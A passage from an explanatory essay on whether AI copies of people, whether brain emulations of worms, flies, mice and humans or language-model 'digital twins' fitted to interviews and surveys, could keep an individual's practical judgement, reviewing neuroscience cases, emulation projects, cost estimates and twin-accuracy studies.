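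Reports from people who know the patients show a clearer loss. *Acquired Personality Disturbances Associated With Bilateral Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Region* (2000) reports how informants rated 30 of the patients' characteristics as they were before and after the injury. The seven patients with damage on both sides more often had blunted emotions and apathy than the 36 whose damage lay outside the prefrontal area. Informants' memories are less exact than scores on a card game, and hardship may colour them. But informants such as spouses see how patients behave in everyday life, which is where EVR failed.

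*Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* lists similar personality changes after damage to several regions besides this one, including the front of the temporal lobes and part of the hypothalamus. Engineers therefore could not check an AI's judgement by inspecting a single part of it.

### People who can hardly move

If bodily signals were essential to good judgement, people who had lost most of the use of their bodies should have seriously impaired judgement. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after damage to the brainstem. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes.

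Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of people with locked-in syndrome in 2011. They wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association, and 91 replied. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about their quality of life, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. Unhappy people may have been less willing to reply, so the true proportion of happy people could be lower. Even so, the survey counts against Dourado's claim that a mind cut off from its accustomed body would almost certainly go insane.

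The survey measured happiness and did not test judgement. The gambling task provides more direct evidence. In 2001, Naomi North and Ronan O'Carroll found that people with spinal injuries in the neck, whose brains receive much less information from the body, did about as well on it as uninjured people. The ability to read other people may be more vulnerable. Francesca Pistoia and colleagues reported in 2010 that locked-in patients were worse than healthy people at recognising negative facial expressions. This may be because people normally copy a face slightly with their own muscles to help them read it, though brain damage might also explain the result.

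These people's hearts still beat, they digest food, and hormones reach their brains through the blood. Many people with locked-in syndrome can still feel touch. All of these people also learned what they know about others during years of ordinary movement. The studies suggest that an adult can lose most movement and much bodily feedback and still keep his mind, which is encouraging for a copy with a crude virtual body. They can't show what would happen to a copy with no bodily signals.

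Damasio's theory allows for such a copy. *Unconscious knowledge* describes an "as-if" loop in the theory, in which the brain recreates the effect of a bodily state without involving the body. The theory supposes that experienced people usually take this short cut. If that is right, a copied accountant might still feel uneasy about a charming partner, as long as engineers had reproduced the circuits that represent the body. The copy might find it harder to form new warnings of this kind, because the original ones came from a body that actually felt sick.

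### What a slightly wrong copy might lose

Suppose a housing association makes an AI copy of its finance director, and a fault in the copy affects the circuits that EVR lost. The copy passes an accountancy examination and explains in an interview why one should never give a contract to a builder with a record of unpaid debts. A month later, it gives such a builder the contract for a new roof, after spending three weeks choosing the paper for the tender documents. Neither the examination nor the interview would have revealed the fault, just as EVR's test scores did not reveal his.

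A high IQ and good answers about how people behave therefore can't prove that a copy has kept its template's judgement. The association would need tests closer to the work itself. In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess ran such a test by sending patients with frontal injuries to a shopping street with a list of errands and a few rules. Patients with good IQs broke rules and left errands undone. A similar test for the copied director might be a month of real invoices, interruptions and plausible salesmen, with a person checking its decisions before they took effect. Colleagues who know the director well could also say whether the copy behaves like him. The same caution applies to AI systems that were never copied from anyone, since they can also act badly despite giving good answers.

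Patients like EVR are rare, and researchers often study them because their lives have gone badly wrong. People with similar damage who manage well may never see a neurologist. Natural injuries also usually damage more than one brain region, so nobody can be sure which part of the lost tissue mattered most.

Copying errors might also differ greatly from a surgeon's cut. If small random errors were spread over the whole brain, intelligence and judgement might decline together, and ordinary tests would then give some warning. A consistent error in how the model treats one chemical, or in its rules for plasticity, could have more selective effects. For example, drugs for Parkinson's disease that imitate the brain chemical dopamine remove no tissue and act on many parts of the brain at once, yet some patients who take them begin to gamble compulsively. Most improve when their doctors lower the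 dose or stop the drug. A copy with a comparable error might also be repairable, but only after someone noticed that it was behaving out of character.

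## What brain emulations can reproduce so far

No laboratory can yet copy a human brain well enough to test whether the copy has kept its judgement. The best evidence so far on the second premise, that a copy can keep what its template learned, comes from much smaller animals. Researchers have built models of worm, fly and fish brains that reproduce some behaviour common to the whole species, but they have not yet shown that a model can reproduce anything one particular animal learned.

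### Recording, mapping and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three stages: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and running a model built from both. Suppose engineers want to copy a social worker who has learned that parents who answer every question instantly have often rehearsed. When she hears this, she asks about something they are unlikely to have rehearsed, such as what the child had for breakfast.

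Researchers can record activity in a living brain by inserting electrodes, which detect each electrical pulse, or spike, from up to a few thousand cells. They can also make cells glow when active and film them, which covers many more cells but often misses single spikes. Modellers use the recordings to work out how each cell responds to its inputs. To copy the social worker's skill, they would ideally record her brain while she listened to a parent giving rehearsed answers. But both methods are invasive in mammals, and most recordings last only minutes or hours, so the data would miss nearly all the situations she knows how to handle.

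Researchers map a brain's wiring after death. They cut the preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each cell from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes. The resulting map, called a connectome, records which cells connect and how many synapses, or signalling junctions, they share. The social worker's skill probably depends largely on which connections she has and how strong they are. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry, which helps determine its strength. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and lets researchers stain some of the relevant molecules.

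Finally, modellers write equations for the cells, set the values in them using the recordings and the map, and connect the model to a body, usually a simulated one. A copy of the social worker would have to notice that an answer came too quickly and think to ask about breakfast. It would also have to remember the reply ten minutes later, so the connections between its simulated cells would need to change as it ran.

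Researchers have not completed all three stages for any animal. The table gives Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for recording and mapping, with cell counts from the report's web edition:

| Animal | Nerve cells | Best recording of single cells | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about half the cells | about ten complete maps |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% of the brain | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
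| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | tens of thousands of cells | complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 million cells | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | tiny areas, in hospital patients | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% of the brain |

Mapping large brains is mainly a problem of money and labour, because dead tissue doesn't have to be scanned quickly. Recording their activity is harder because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect full recordings of mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. Modellers would instead have to infer how the cells behave from their wiring and chemistry. Nobody can do this reliably yet, and the plan is to learn how in small animals.

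### The worm and the zebrafish larva

John White and colleagues published a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*'s nervous system in 1986, pieced together from several animals. Modellers have since connected simulations of that nervous system to simulated bodies that crawl. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced of these models uses fixed connection strengths, cannot learn, and does not copy any individual worm.

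Real worms learn from experience. A worm that has found plenty of food at 20°C will later crawl towards places at about that temperature, while one that fed somewhere cooler will look for cooler places. A faithful copy of one worm would share its preference, but a model of a generic worm can't be tested in this way because it has no feeding history.

In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, mentions a common objection that if decades with the worm's map have not produced a convincing digital worm, there is little hope of copying a larger brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second. The best recordings cover half the cells in a worm held still, and less than a third in one that moves freely.

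This defence is fair, because modellers never had the data they needed. But it also means that a wiring map was not enough to model even the worm's roughly 300 cells. Modellers expect to have a map of the human brain without full recordings, so they will face the same problem on a much larger scale.

The zebrafish larva is easier to film because it is transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 cells in one larva while it did behavioural tasks, then scanned its brain. Modellers can use such matched data, which are rare, to check whether a model built from an animal's wiring behaves as that animal's cells did. Existing models of the larva reproduce how it holds its eyes steady and how it turns to follow a moving pattern. Healthy larvae generally do both, so reproducing these behaviours shows nothing about what one larva learned.

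### The fruit fly

In October 2024, a group of laboratories called the FlyWire Consortium published a complete map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 nerve cells and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model. They treated each cell as a leaky container that fills with input and fires when full. In simplified form, the voltage V of a cell changes by this rule:

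τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

V₀ is the cell's resting voltage, I is the input from other cells, and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When the cell's voltage, V, reaches a threshold, the cell fires and V drops back. The number of synapses between two cells sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical that the sending cell probably uses determines whether that cell excites or inhibits the other.

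This simple model did surprisingly well. When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the cells that extend the mouthparts, in a pattern that roughly matched recordings from real flies. The model also identified the circuit for cleaning the antennae. Wiring therefore carries a lot of information about behaviour. But Schons notes that most of the model brain was inactive during the feeding test, and that the model didn't fly, socialise, learn or sing.

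Male flies learn to court less after mated females repeatedly reject them, which is about as close as flies come to social experience. FlyWire mapped a single female's brain, so the map may contain traces of what she had learned, but the modellers had no record of her behaviour to compare with the model's. The model's connection strengths were also fixed, so repeated exposure to sugar would not change its response.

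In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate, next to a display of flickering brain cells. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote in an announcement, which Human Progress republished as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, that the emulated brain's own circuits drove several behaviours. Chief executive Michael Andregg posted that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. TechYes pointed out that the company had not yet published a paper and that nobody independent had checked the claim.

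A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method:

1. Something happens in the simulated world, such as a leg touching sugar, and activates the matching sensory cells in Shiu's model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads the activity of a few cells that carry commands from the brain to the body.
4. Ready-made controllers turn those commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

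A real fly has over a thousand such command cells. The team used only a few and chose by hand how they should affect the body. Eon Systems says that the model largely lacks learning and plasticity, and that the activity shown prominently in the video, in the visual part of the model, is "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

Critics objected that most of the behaviour came from the body rather than the brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that in a real fly, about 15,000 cells in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated steps. Eon's fly has none of these cells, only a controller that could already make the body walk. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have replaced the brain and produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that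 a body with this much built-in control can make even random signals look like fly behaviour.

Two other projects support the critics. *The digital sphinx* connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body, then trained a program between the two to produce a fly's walking movements. If a worm's wiring can be used this way, realistic walking is weak evidence that a simulated fly has a fly's brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically without a copied brain, controlled by an artificial network that researchers trained on recordings of real flies' movements.

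Andregg answered that uploading comes in degrees. His critics reply that by this definition Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Eon did useful engineering by connecting a brain model to a body, and it describes the limits carefully in its technical account. The Carboncopies Foundation raises an issue that matters more for the second premise, which is whether an upload carries an individual's memories or connection strengths. Eon has not shown that its fly does. The 2025 report's web edition discloses that Shiu, who worked on Eon's fly and co-wrote the report, owns shares in the company.

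Better maps should remove some of these weaknesses. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts the male's whole central nervous system at over 166,000 cells. With the nerve cord included, modellers could try to produce walking from the fly's own wiring.

### The mouse and the human

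Mice have a social life closer to ours. A mouse that has lost fights with a cage-mate learns to avoid it. A faithful emulation of that mouse would avoid the cage-mate too, and perhaps behave normally with a stranger.

Modellers are far from being able to test whether an AI modelled on a mature human mind would understand people and institutions better. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, with about 120,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Models cover single regions, such as a column of about 50,000 cells in the visual cortex. Even a perfect copy of this tissue would not contain the mouse's knowledge of its rivals, because that knowledge depends on many other parts of the brain.

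Experiments on living mice support the idea that memories have a physical basis that could be copied. In 2012, Xu Liu and colleagues marked cells that were active in a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory, while it learned to fear a particular cage. When they later activated those cells with light in a different cage, the mouse froze, so activating the cells was enough to bring back some of the learned fear. But the rest of the mouse's brain connections were already in place, and modellers would have to reproduce them.

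Researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 nerve cells. A team at Fudan University in China nevertheless ran a model with 86 billion cells in 2024, using 14,000 graphics processors. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which would take about ten hours.

Schons explains that the Fudan team estimated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one of the researchers, and that the scan was much too coarse to show individual cells. The team also gave each cell an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model shows that computers can handle a network with as many cells as a human brain, but it could not have kept the researcher's memories, because the scan did not record the connections that hold them.

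The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. This "digital twin" would model a brain rather than be fitted to a person's answers, and there are doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful.

### Why learning is the central gap

Plasticity shaped the connections that let the social worker recognise a rehearsed answer. A copy with fixed connections might keep that skill if the map captured the strengths of those connections accurately, but it couldn't learn on the job. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that such a copy might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is shorter than a home visit.

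Modellers already have some rules for plasticity. In one well-known rule, a connection gets stronger when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker when it fires just after. If the two spikes are Δt milliseconds apart, the strength w changes by:

- Δw = +A × e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending cell fires first
- Δw = −B × e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving cell fires first

A and B set the size of the change, and τ sets how close together the spikes must be to have much effect. The rule fits many laboratory experiments, but learning in a living brain also depends on dopamine, stress hormones and sleep. Some changes fade within a second, others last for hours, and cells grow new synapses and lose old ones over days or weeks.

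The correct rules are difficult to find because researchers would need to watch the same synapses change over hours or days. The methods that show synapses in most detail destroy the tissue, so they capture only one moment. Researchers can follow some synapses in living mice for weeks with gentler methods, but they see far fewer synapses and much less of their chemistry. They can also measure cells in a dish repeatedly, though those cells may not behave as they would in a brain.

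If a copy's learning rules were slightly wrong, its character might change. The memo compares such errors to the effects of long-term drug use. Benzodiazepines, a group of tranquillisers, impair the formation of new memories, and some antidepressants alter how people process emotion. A copy of the social worker with a similar fault might recognise rehearsed answers perfectly in its first week, but by its third month have become less wary of charming parents or forgotten what they told it a month earlier.

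According to the memo, the brain's moment-to-moment working is much less fragile, because patients who lose a lot of tissue can often still think and speak. EVR's case is a reason for caution, since he thought and spoke very well after his operation but could no longer manage his life. The comparison with drugs is also only an analogy, because a living brain can compensate for some of a drug's effects, whereas errors in a model might accumulate until it reached states that no living brain could be in.

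Experts don't entirely agree on whether a model must be able to learn to count as an emulation. Schons lists plasticity among the parts that any viable emulation needs. However, the short list of requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" in the web edition of the 2025 report covers the number and types of cells, their wiring and their timing, but not plasticity. A model could therefore meet those requirements without being able to remember new events.

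Researchers could test directly whether a copy keeps something learned. Flies learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. A laboratory could teach ten flies to avoid one smell and ten to avoid another, then scan all twenty without telling the modellers which fly had learned which smell. If each model avoided the smell its fly had learned to avoid, copying would have preserved a memory. At the recent price of about $100 per cell, each brain map would cost about $14 million. Schons expects the price to fall to a few hundred thousand dollars per fly once software does nearly all the checking, so all twenty maps might then cost several million.

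Even a clear success would involve only a simple, recent memory in a fly's small brain. The social worker's skill took years to acquire and probably involves many brain regions, so it would be much harder to copy. But if models repeatedly failed to reproduce the flies' memories, supporters of copying would have little reason to expect them to reproduce her skill.

### Costs and dates

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per cell for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on fish larvae. At $100 per cell, a human map would still cost $8.6 trillion. The cost would have to fall to one cent per cell to bring the total down to about $1 billion.

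*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a three-page summary of the report, estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million cells would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could happen within a decade. It puts a mouse project at $1 billion or more and a human one at $10 billion or more. The authors think the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, not computing power.

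In his companion essay, Schons expects that if work on small brains succeeds, the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He admits that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Extrapolating from current equipment prices, he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, so his lower total for a human emulation assumes that prices will fall further.

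Others agree that human brain emulation will happen eventually. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article from the Allen Institute, Muir says scientists now regard it as "a matter of when, not if". But Schons's dates are not for a copy of one person. He expects modellers to combine data from many brains to get enough coverage, so the first emulations would be "generic, rather than personality-preserving" and would lack the social worker's experience.

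AI might speed up the work, particularly tracing cells. Schons doubts that it would shorten every step, because preparing and imaging tissue takes time however good the software is. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly suggests that human emulation could arrive several years after human-level AI, but probably not within months.

The memo also estimates what an emulation would cost to run. Its calculation depends mainly on memory. It assumes that a brain has 170 trillion synapses and that each takes 32 bytes to store with its plasticity, which comes to about 5.4 million gigabytes. Storing some numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 million. The author then considers dropping the weakest connections to save more. The chip in the calculation is the H100, an AI processor made by Nvidia, which holds 80 gigabytes and rents for about $2 an hour:

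| Case | Memory in gigabytes | Divided by 80 | Chips, as rounded by the author | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connections dropped | 3.5 million | 43,750 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Some dropped | 2 million | 25,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Many dropped | 1 million | 12,500 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

In the middle case, a 37-hour week would cost about $1.5 million. The author thinks an emulation might run at up to five times human speed, which would reduce the cost to $8,000 per hour of the emulation's own time. That is still 40 times the memo's allowance of $200 an hour for a senior professional.

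These are one author's rough estimates, made with the help of an AI system, and nobody has tested them on a working emulation. Chips will probably become cheaper, and modellers may find more efficient methods. But the two cheaper cases assume that a brain can lose many of its weakest connections without harm. If some of those connections hold skills that the social worker seldom uses, removing them would save money but lose skills the buyer wanted.

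### Whether partial copies would come first

Researchers will probably learn how brains work in general before they can copy one person's brain faithfully. For instance, they might discover how the cortex learns from a few examples while they still can't map anyone's memories. AI developers could then build that method into a system that, like the brain-inspired AI Eth describes, contains nothing from any particular person's experience.

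*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines partial brain emulations as systems that have some of the features that make human brains powerful but do not need to speak, think or learn. These systems are a problem for anyone who supports emulation research in the hope of getting AI with an adult's practical understanding, because the research could produce useful parts for other AI for decades before it produced a faithful copy of a human brain.

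A reader of that essay asked whether it defined the research fairly, since a project to emulate a whole person has a different goal. Such a project could choose methods to suit that goal and keep some results private. But it would still have to work out the general rules along the way, and it would have little control over what other laboratories published.

AI developers may have little use for emulated parts of a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. The paper's average estimate of its current contribution is about 3 per cent, and the most likely value is zero. On these figures, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Past contributions are an uncertain guide, however, because researchers have never had a complete working model of a mammal's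 brain to borrow from.

If this reply is right, partial emulations are less dangerous, but it is no easier to defend the claim that a copied adult would understand people better than other AIs would. Text-trained models already exist and will have had decades more development by the time a faithful human copy appears, so the copy would have to understand people better than those later models do.

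Supporters could also accept that a generic emulation will come first, then educate it like Turing's child machine if its plasticity worked properly. At $40,000 an hour, twenty years of continuous running would cost about $7 billion. Running it at five times human speed would reduce the cost to $1.4 billion and the time to four years, but its teachers would then seem slow to it.

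## Models fitted to individual people's answers and choices

Suppose the personnel manager of a bus company is about to retire. In thirty years she has learned that when several drivers at one depot complain about the rota, the cause is often a supervisor who does favours for friends. The company would like a digital twin that can still recognise this pattern after she has gone. It can't yet copy her brain, but it can fit a model to her interviews, questionnaire answers and emails. Researchers have already built and tested digital twins of more than 3,000 people.

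For a digital twin, the second premise depends on whether the twin predicts what the person says or does in situations its builders didn't use to fit it.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 people who roughly matched the US population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours. It followed a script by sociologists about people's life stories and views on current issues, and added its own follow-up questions. To build an agent, the team put one person's whole transcript into a large language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

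The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, and the agents completed the same tasks. The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The agents matched their person's answers 68.85 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for random guessing.

People don't always agree with themselves either. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25 per cent of their answers. Park and colleagues therefore scaled the agents' scores:

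normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats

Suppose the personnel manager answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers, it scores 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85, which was the agents' average. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics averaged 0.71, which would mean matching about 57 of her answers. The interview would therefore add about 11 correct answers.

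Guessing would score about 0.33, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that the twin captures 85 per cent of the manager. Scores can also exceed 1. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always gives her usual answer matches her 80 per cent of the time, and scores 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.18. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, this model does well because it is more consistent than the person.

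A later revision of the paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and looked at where the correct answers came from. The interviews contained a direct answer to about one in ten survey questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The model makes such inferences by combining a fact about the person with general knowledge about people. For example, it can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

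Park and colleagues also found that deleting a random 80 per cent of each interview reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points. Broad facts about a person seem to be enough to predict many survey answers, so the survey is a weak test of whether a twin has kept thirty years of experience with drivers.

The games were closer to real conduct because participants had to make decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based agents in the revision missed people's choices by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting that everyone would make the average choice. When the participants played again, their own choices differed by 0.21. The interviews therefore helped the model a good deal in predicting what people would say, but not measurably in predicting what they would do with money.

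### Testing twins on new questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset that other researchers can use to build twins. In four sessions lasting about 2.4 hours in total, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. They also took part in well-known experiments on biased judgement. The team gave a language model most of each person's answers as text and asked it to predict the rest, which came from 16 of the bias experiments and a study of what people would buy at various prices.

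The twins were 71.72 per cent accurate, and people repeating their own answers were 81.72 per cent accurate, so the twins' scaled score was about 0.88. But random guessing was 59.17 per cent accurate, because near misses earned partial credit, and its scaled score was 0.72. The twins' accuracy was a little over halfway between that of random guessing and that of people repeating their own answers.

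Some of the twins' mistakes came from knowing more than the people they modelled. Asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of the twins correctly answered 54, although most people don't know. Another question described a vaccine that carried a 5 per cent risk of death but prevented a flu that killed 10 per cent of patients. About 45 per cent of the people refused it, compared with 4 per cent of their twins. These errors matter to anyone who wants to predict how staff will react, such as a personnel manager who has to anticipate refusals like these.

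A larger test followed. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share false news. Each twin had its person's earlier answers and faced the same new questions. Peng and colleagues compared the twins with models that had less information:

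| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus a fraction: the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Giving the same language model hundreds of a person's answers raised its accuracy by only 0.014, and the twins were not significantly more accurate than models given only demographic facts.

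Correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over life as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their backgrounds might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are also one point off but put the two people in the right order. The twins ordered people better than the other models did, but their correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04).

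The correlation was higher for questions about conflict, personality and understanding others, which is mildly encouraging for the bus company. It was lower where people might want to make a good impression, as they often do in a personnel office.

Better language models might improve these results, but the questionnaires also seem to contain too little information. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on the same personal data plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the new question, and its predictions still had a correlation below 0.29 with people's answers. None of the newer language models they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, achieved a correlation above 0.232.

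The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they represented. They also showed better reasoning and more knowledge than those people had. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so the personnel manager's twin might be more accurate than twins of the drivers she deals with.

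Peng and colleagues suggest that such twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as exact copies. But most of a twin's good advice would then come from the underlying language model, which the company could consult without interviewing anyone.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Park and colleagues report a more favourable result in the revision of their paper. They checked whether an agent agreed more often with its own person or with a generic model that was given no information about that person. Agents built from demographic facts agreed more with the generic model (75 per cent) than with the person (61 per cent), much as Peng and colleagues had found. Agents built from both an interview and a survey agreed more with the person (73 per cent) than with the generic model (64 per cent). People agreed with themselves 80 per cent of the time.

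This suggests that a twin can reflect an individual if it has enough relevant information. But the two projects used different questions and models, so the improvement may be partly because the survey was easier to predict than Peng and colleagues' new experiments. Combining interviews with surveys reduced seven of the eight distortions measured in the revision, but not the twins' tendency to choose more rationally than people do.

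*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested whether a model could learn one person's judgement from examples. It gave the model some of an evaluator's past verdicts on pairs of AI responses and asked it to predict others. The model did far better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that always predicted the evaluator's most common verdict. If the personnel manager sides with the driver in most disputes, a program could predict most of her decisions by always siding with the driver, without having learned when she makes exceptions.

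How closely a twin must match a person depends on its purpose. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on twins built from existing survey panels, accepts that every twin loses information and aims only for behaviour that a similar person might have shown. That may be enough for market research, but not for a company that wants a particular manager's knowledge. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that realistic behaviour isn't enough to make twins a reliable substitute for people even in surveys, and that researchers have to check reliability separately for each quantity they want to estimate.

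### Imitating someone in conversation

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues compared recorded answers and did not ask people who knew the participants to judge the agents in conversation. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tried such a test with one of their co-authors in *Who are you?*. Their system drew on ten years of the co-author's private messages and on facts about that person's life, personality and writing style.

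In each round, a friend or colleague of the author chatted for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners and had to say which was the author. They discussed invented emergencies, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. When the system competed with the real author, the judges chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed with another friend imitating the author, they chose the system in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, either result could be due to chance, so the study can't show that the system passes for the author or that it imitates the author better than a friend does.

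Wellyanto and colleagues also report an earlier study, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely a volunteer was to have written them. Current methods failed the test when acquaintances judged the replies but did far better when strangers did. A driver who had met the personnel manager once might therefore accept her twin's messages as hers, while her deputy would notice the difference.

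Even a perfect score would mainly show that the twin sounds like the person it was modelled on. It could copy her writing style and still send an email to the wrong person. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) notes that clones standing in for managers at work combine a personal style with a manager's symbolic authority. Staff might therefore trust a clone's decisions more than its judgement deserved.

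### Centaur and the choices of people in general

Researchers can also fit a model to people's choices without copying anyone in particular. For *Centaur* (2024, later published in *Nature*), Binz, Akata and colleagues rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. They then adjusted an existing language model, Llama 3.1, to predict each choice. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The model reads the instructions, the earlier choices and the winnings, and predicts the participant's next choice.

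Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on better than the original Llama did, and in nearly all the experiments it also did better than models psychologists had designed for the task. Its predictions also remained accurate when the team changed the story around a task or parts of the task's structure. A system like this might learn how people choose without having a template, which bears on the fourth premise, that other kinds of AI have less practical understanding. But the experiments involved tasks such as choosing between slot machines, which is very different from settling a quarrel at a depot.

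Critics dispute what Centaur has learned. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs can't show that a system works the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven.

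Centaur, unlike an emulation, isn't designed to reach its answers the way people do. This matters when circumstances change, even to a company that only wants predictions. In 2025, Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or replaced the instructions in several of the tasks and found that Centaur still often predicted the original participants' choices. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the earlier answers and took too little account of the task.

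Peng and colleagues also built digital twins on Centaur, but these did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1. The researchers think the cause may be Centaur's older Llama base model or the way they presented the questions. So far, training on people in general has not made it easier to copy a particular person.

### Training on brain recordings

A recorded choice shows which option someone took, but little about how they reached it. Patrick Mineault and colleagues, in their 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, proposed training AI on brain activity as well. One of their proposals is for "embodied digital twins", which differ from the twins described so far because they would be fitted to a brain and a body together:

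1. Researchers record the activity of many brain cells while an animal senses its surroundings and moves, and they record its behaviour at the same time.
2. They train a network to predict what the brain and body will do next from what both have just done.
3. They connect the network to a simulated body in a virtual world and check whether it behaves like the animal.

Unlike the emulations of worms and flies, such a model would not have to reproduce the brain's cells or wiring. The roadmap also suggests adjusting existing AI systems to fit human brain recordings, in the hope that they would process information more as people do. If this worked, a model might capture some of what the personnel manager could not describe in an interview about how she reacts to a complaint.

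Two early projects fitted models to brain data, but neither tried to transfer an individual's skill. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a model trained on activity in the visual cortex of mice watching videos. It accounted for the animals' running and eye movements, predicted how cells would respond to new kinds of image, and could be adapted to another mouse with fairly little extra data. But it predicts activity in only one part of the brain and doesn't predict what the mouse will do next. Omer Moussa and colleagues adjusted speech models to fit brain scans of people listening to stories. This improved the models' results on some tests of meaning, which is a gain in general language ability.

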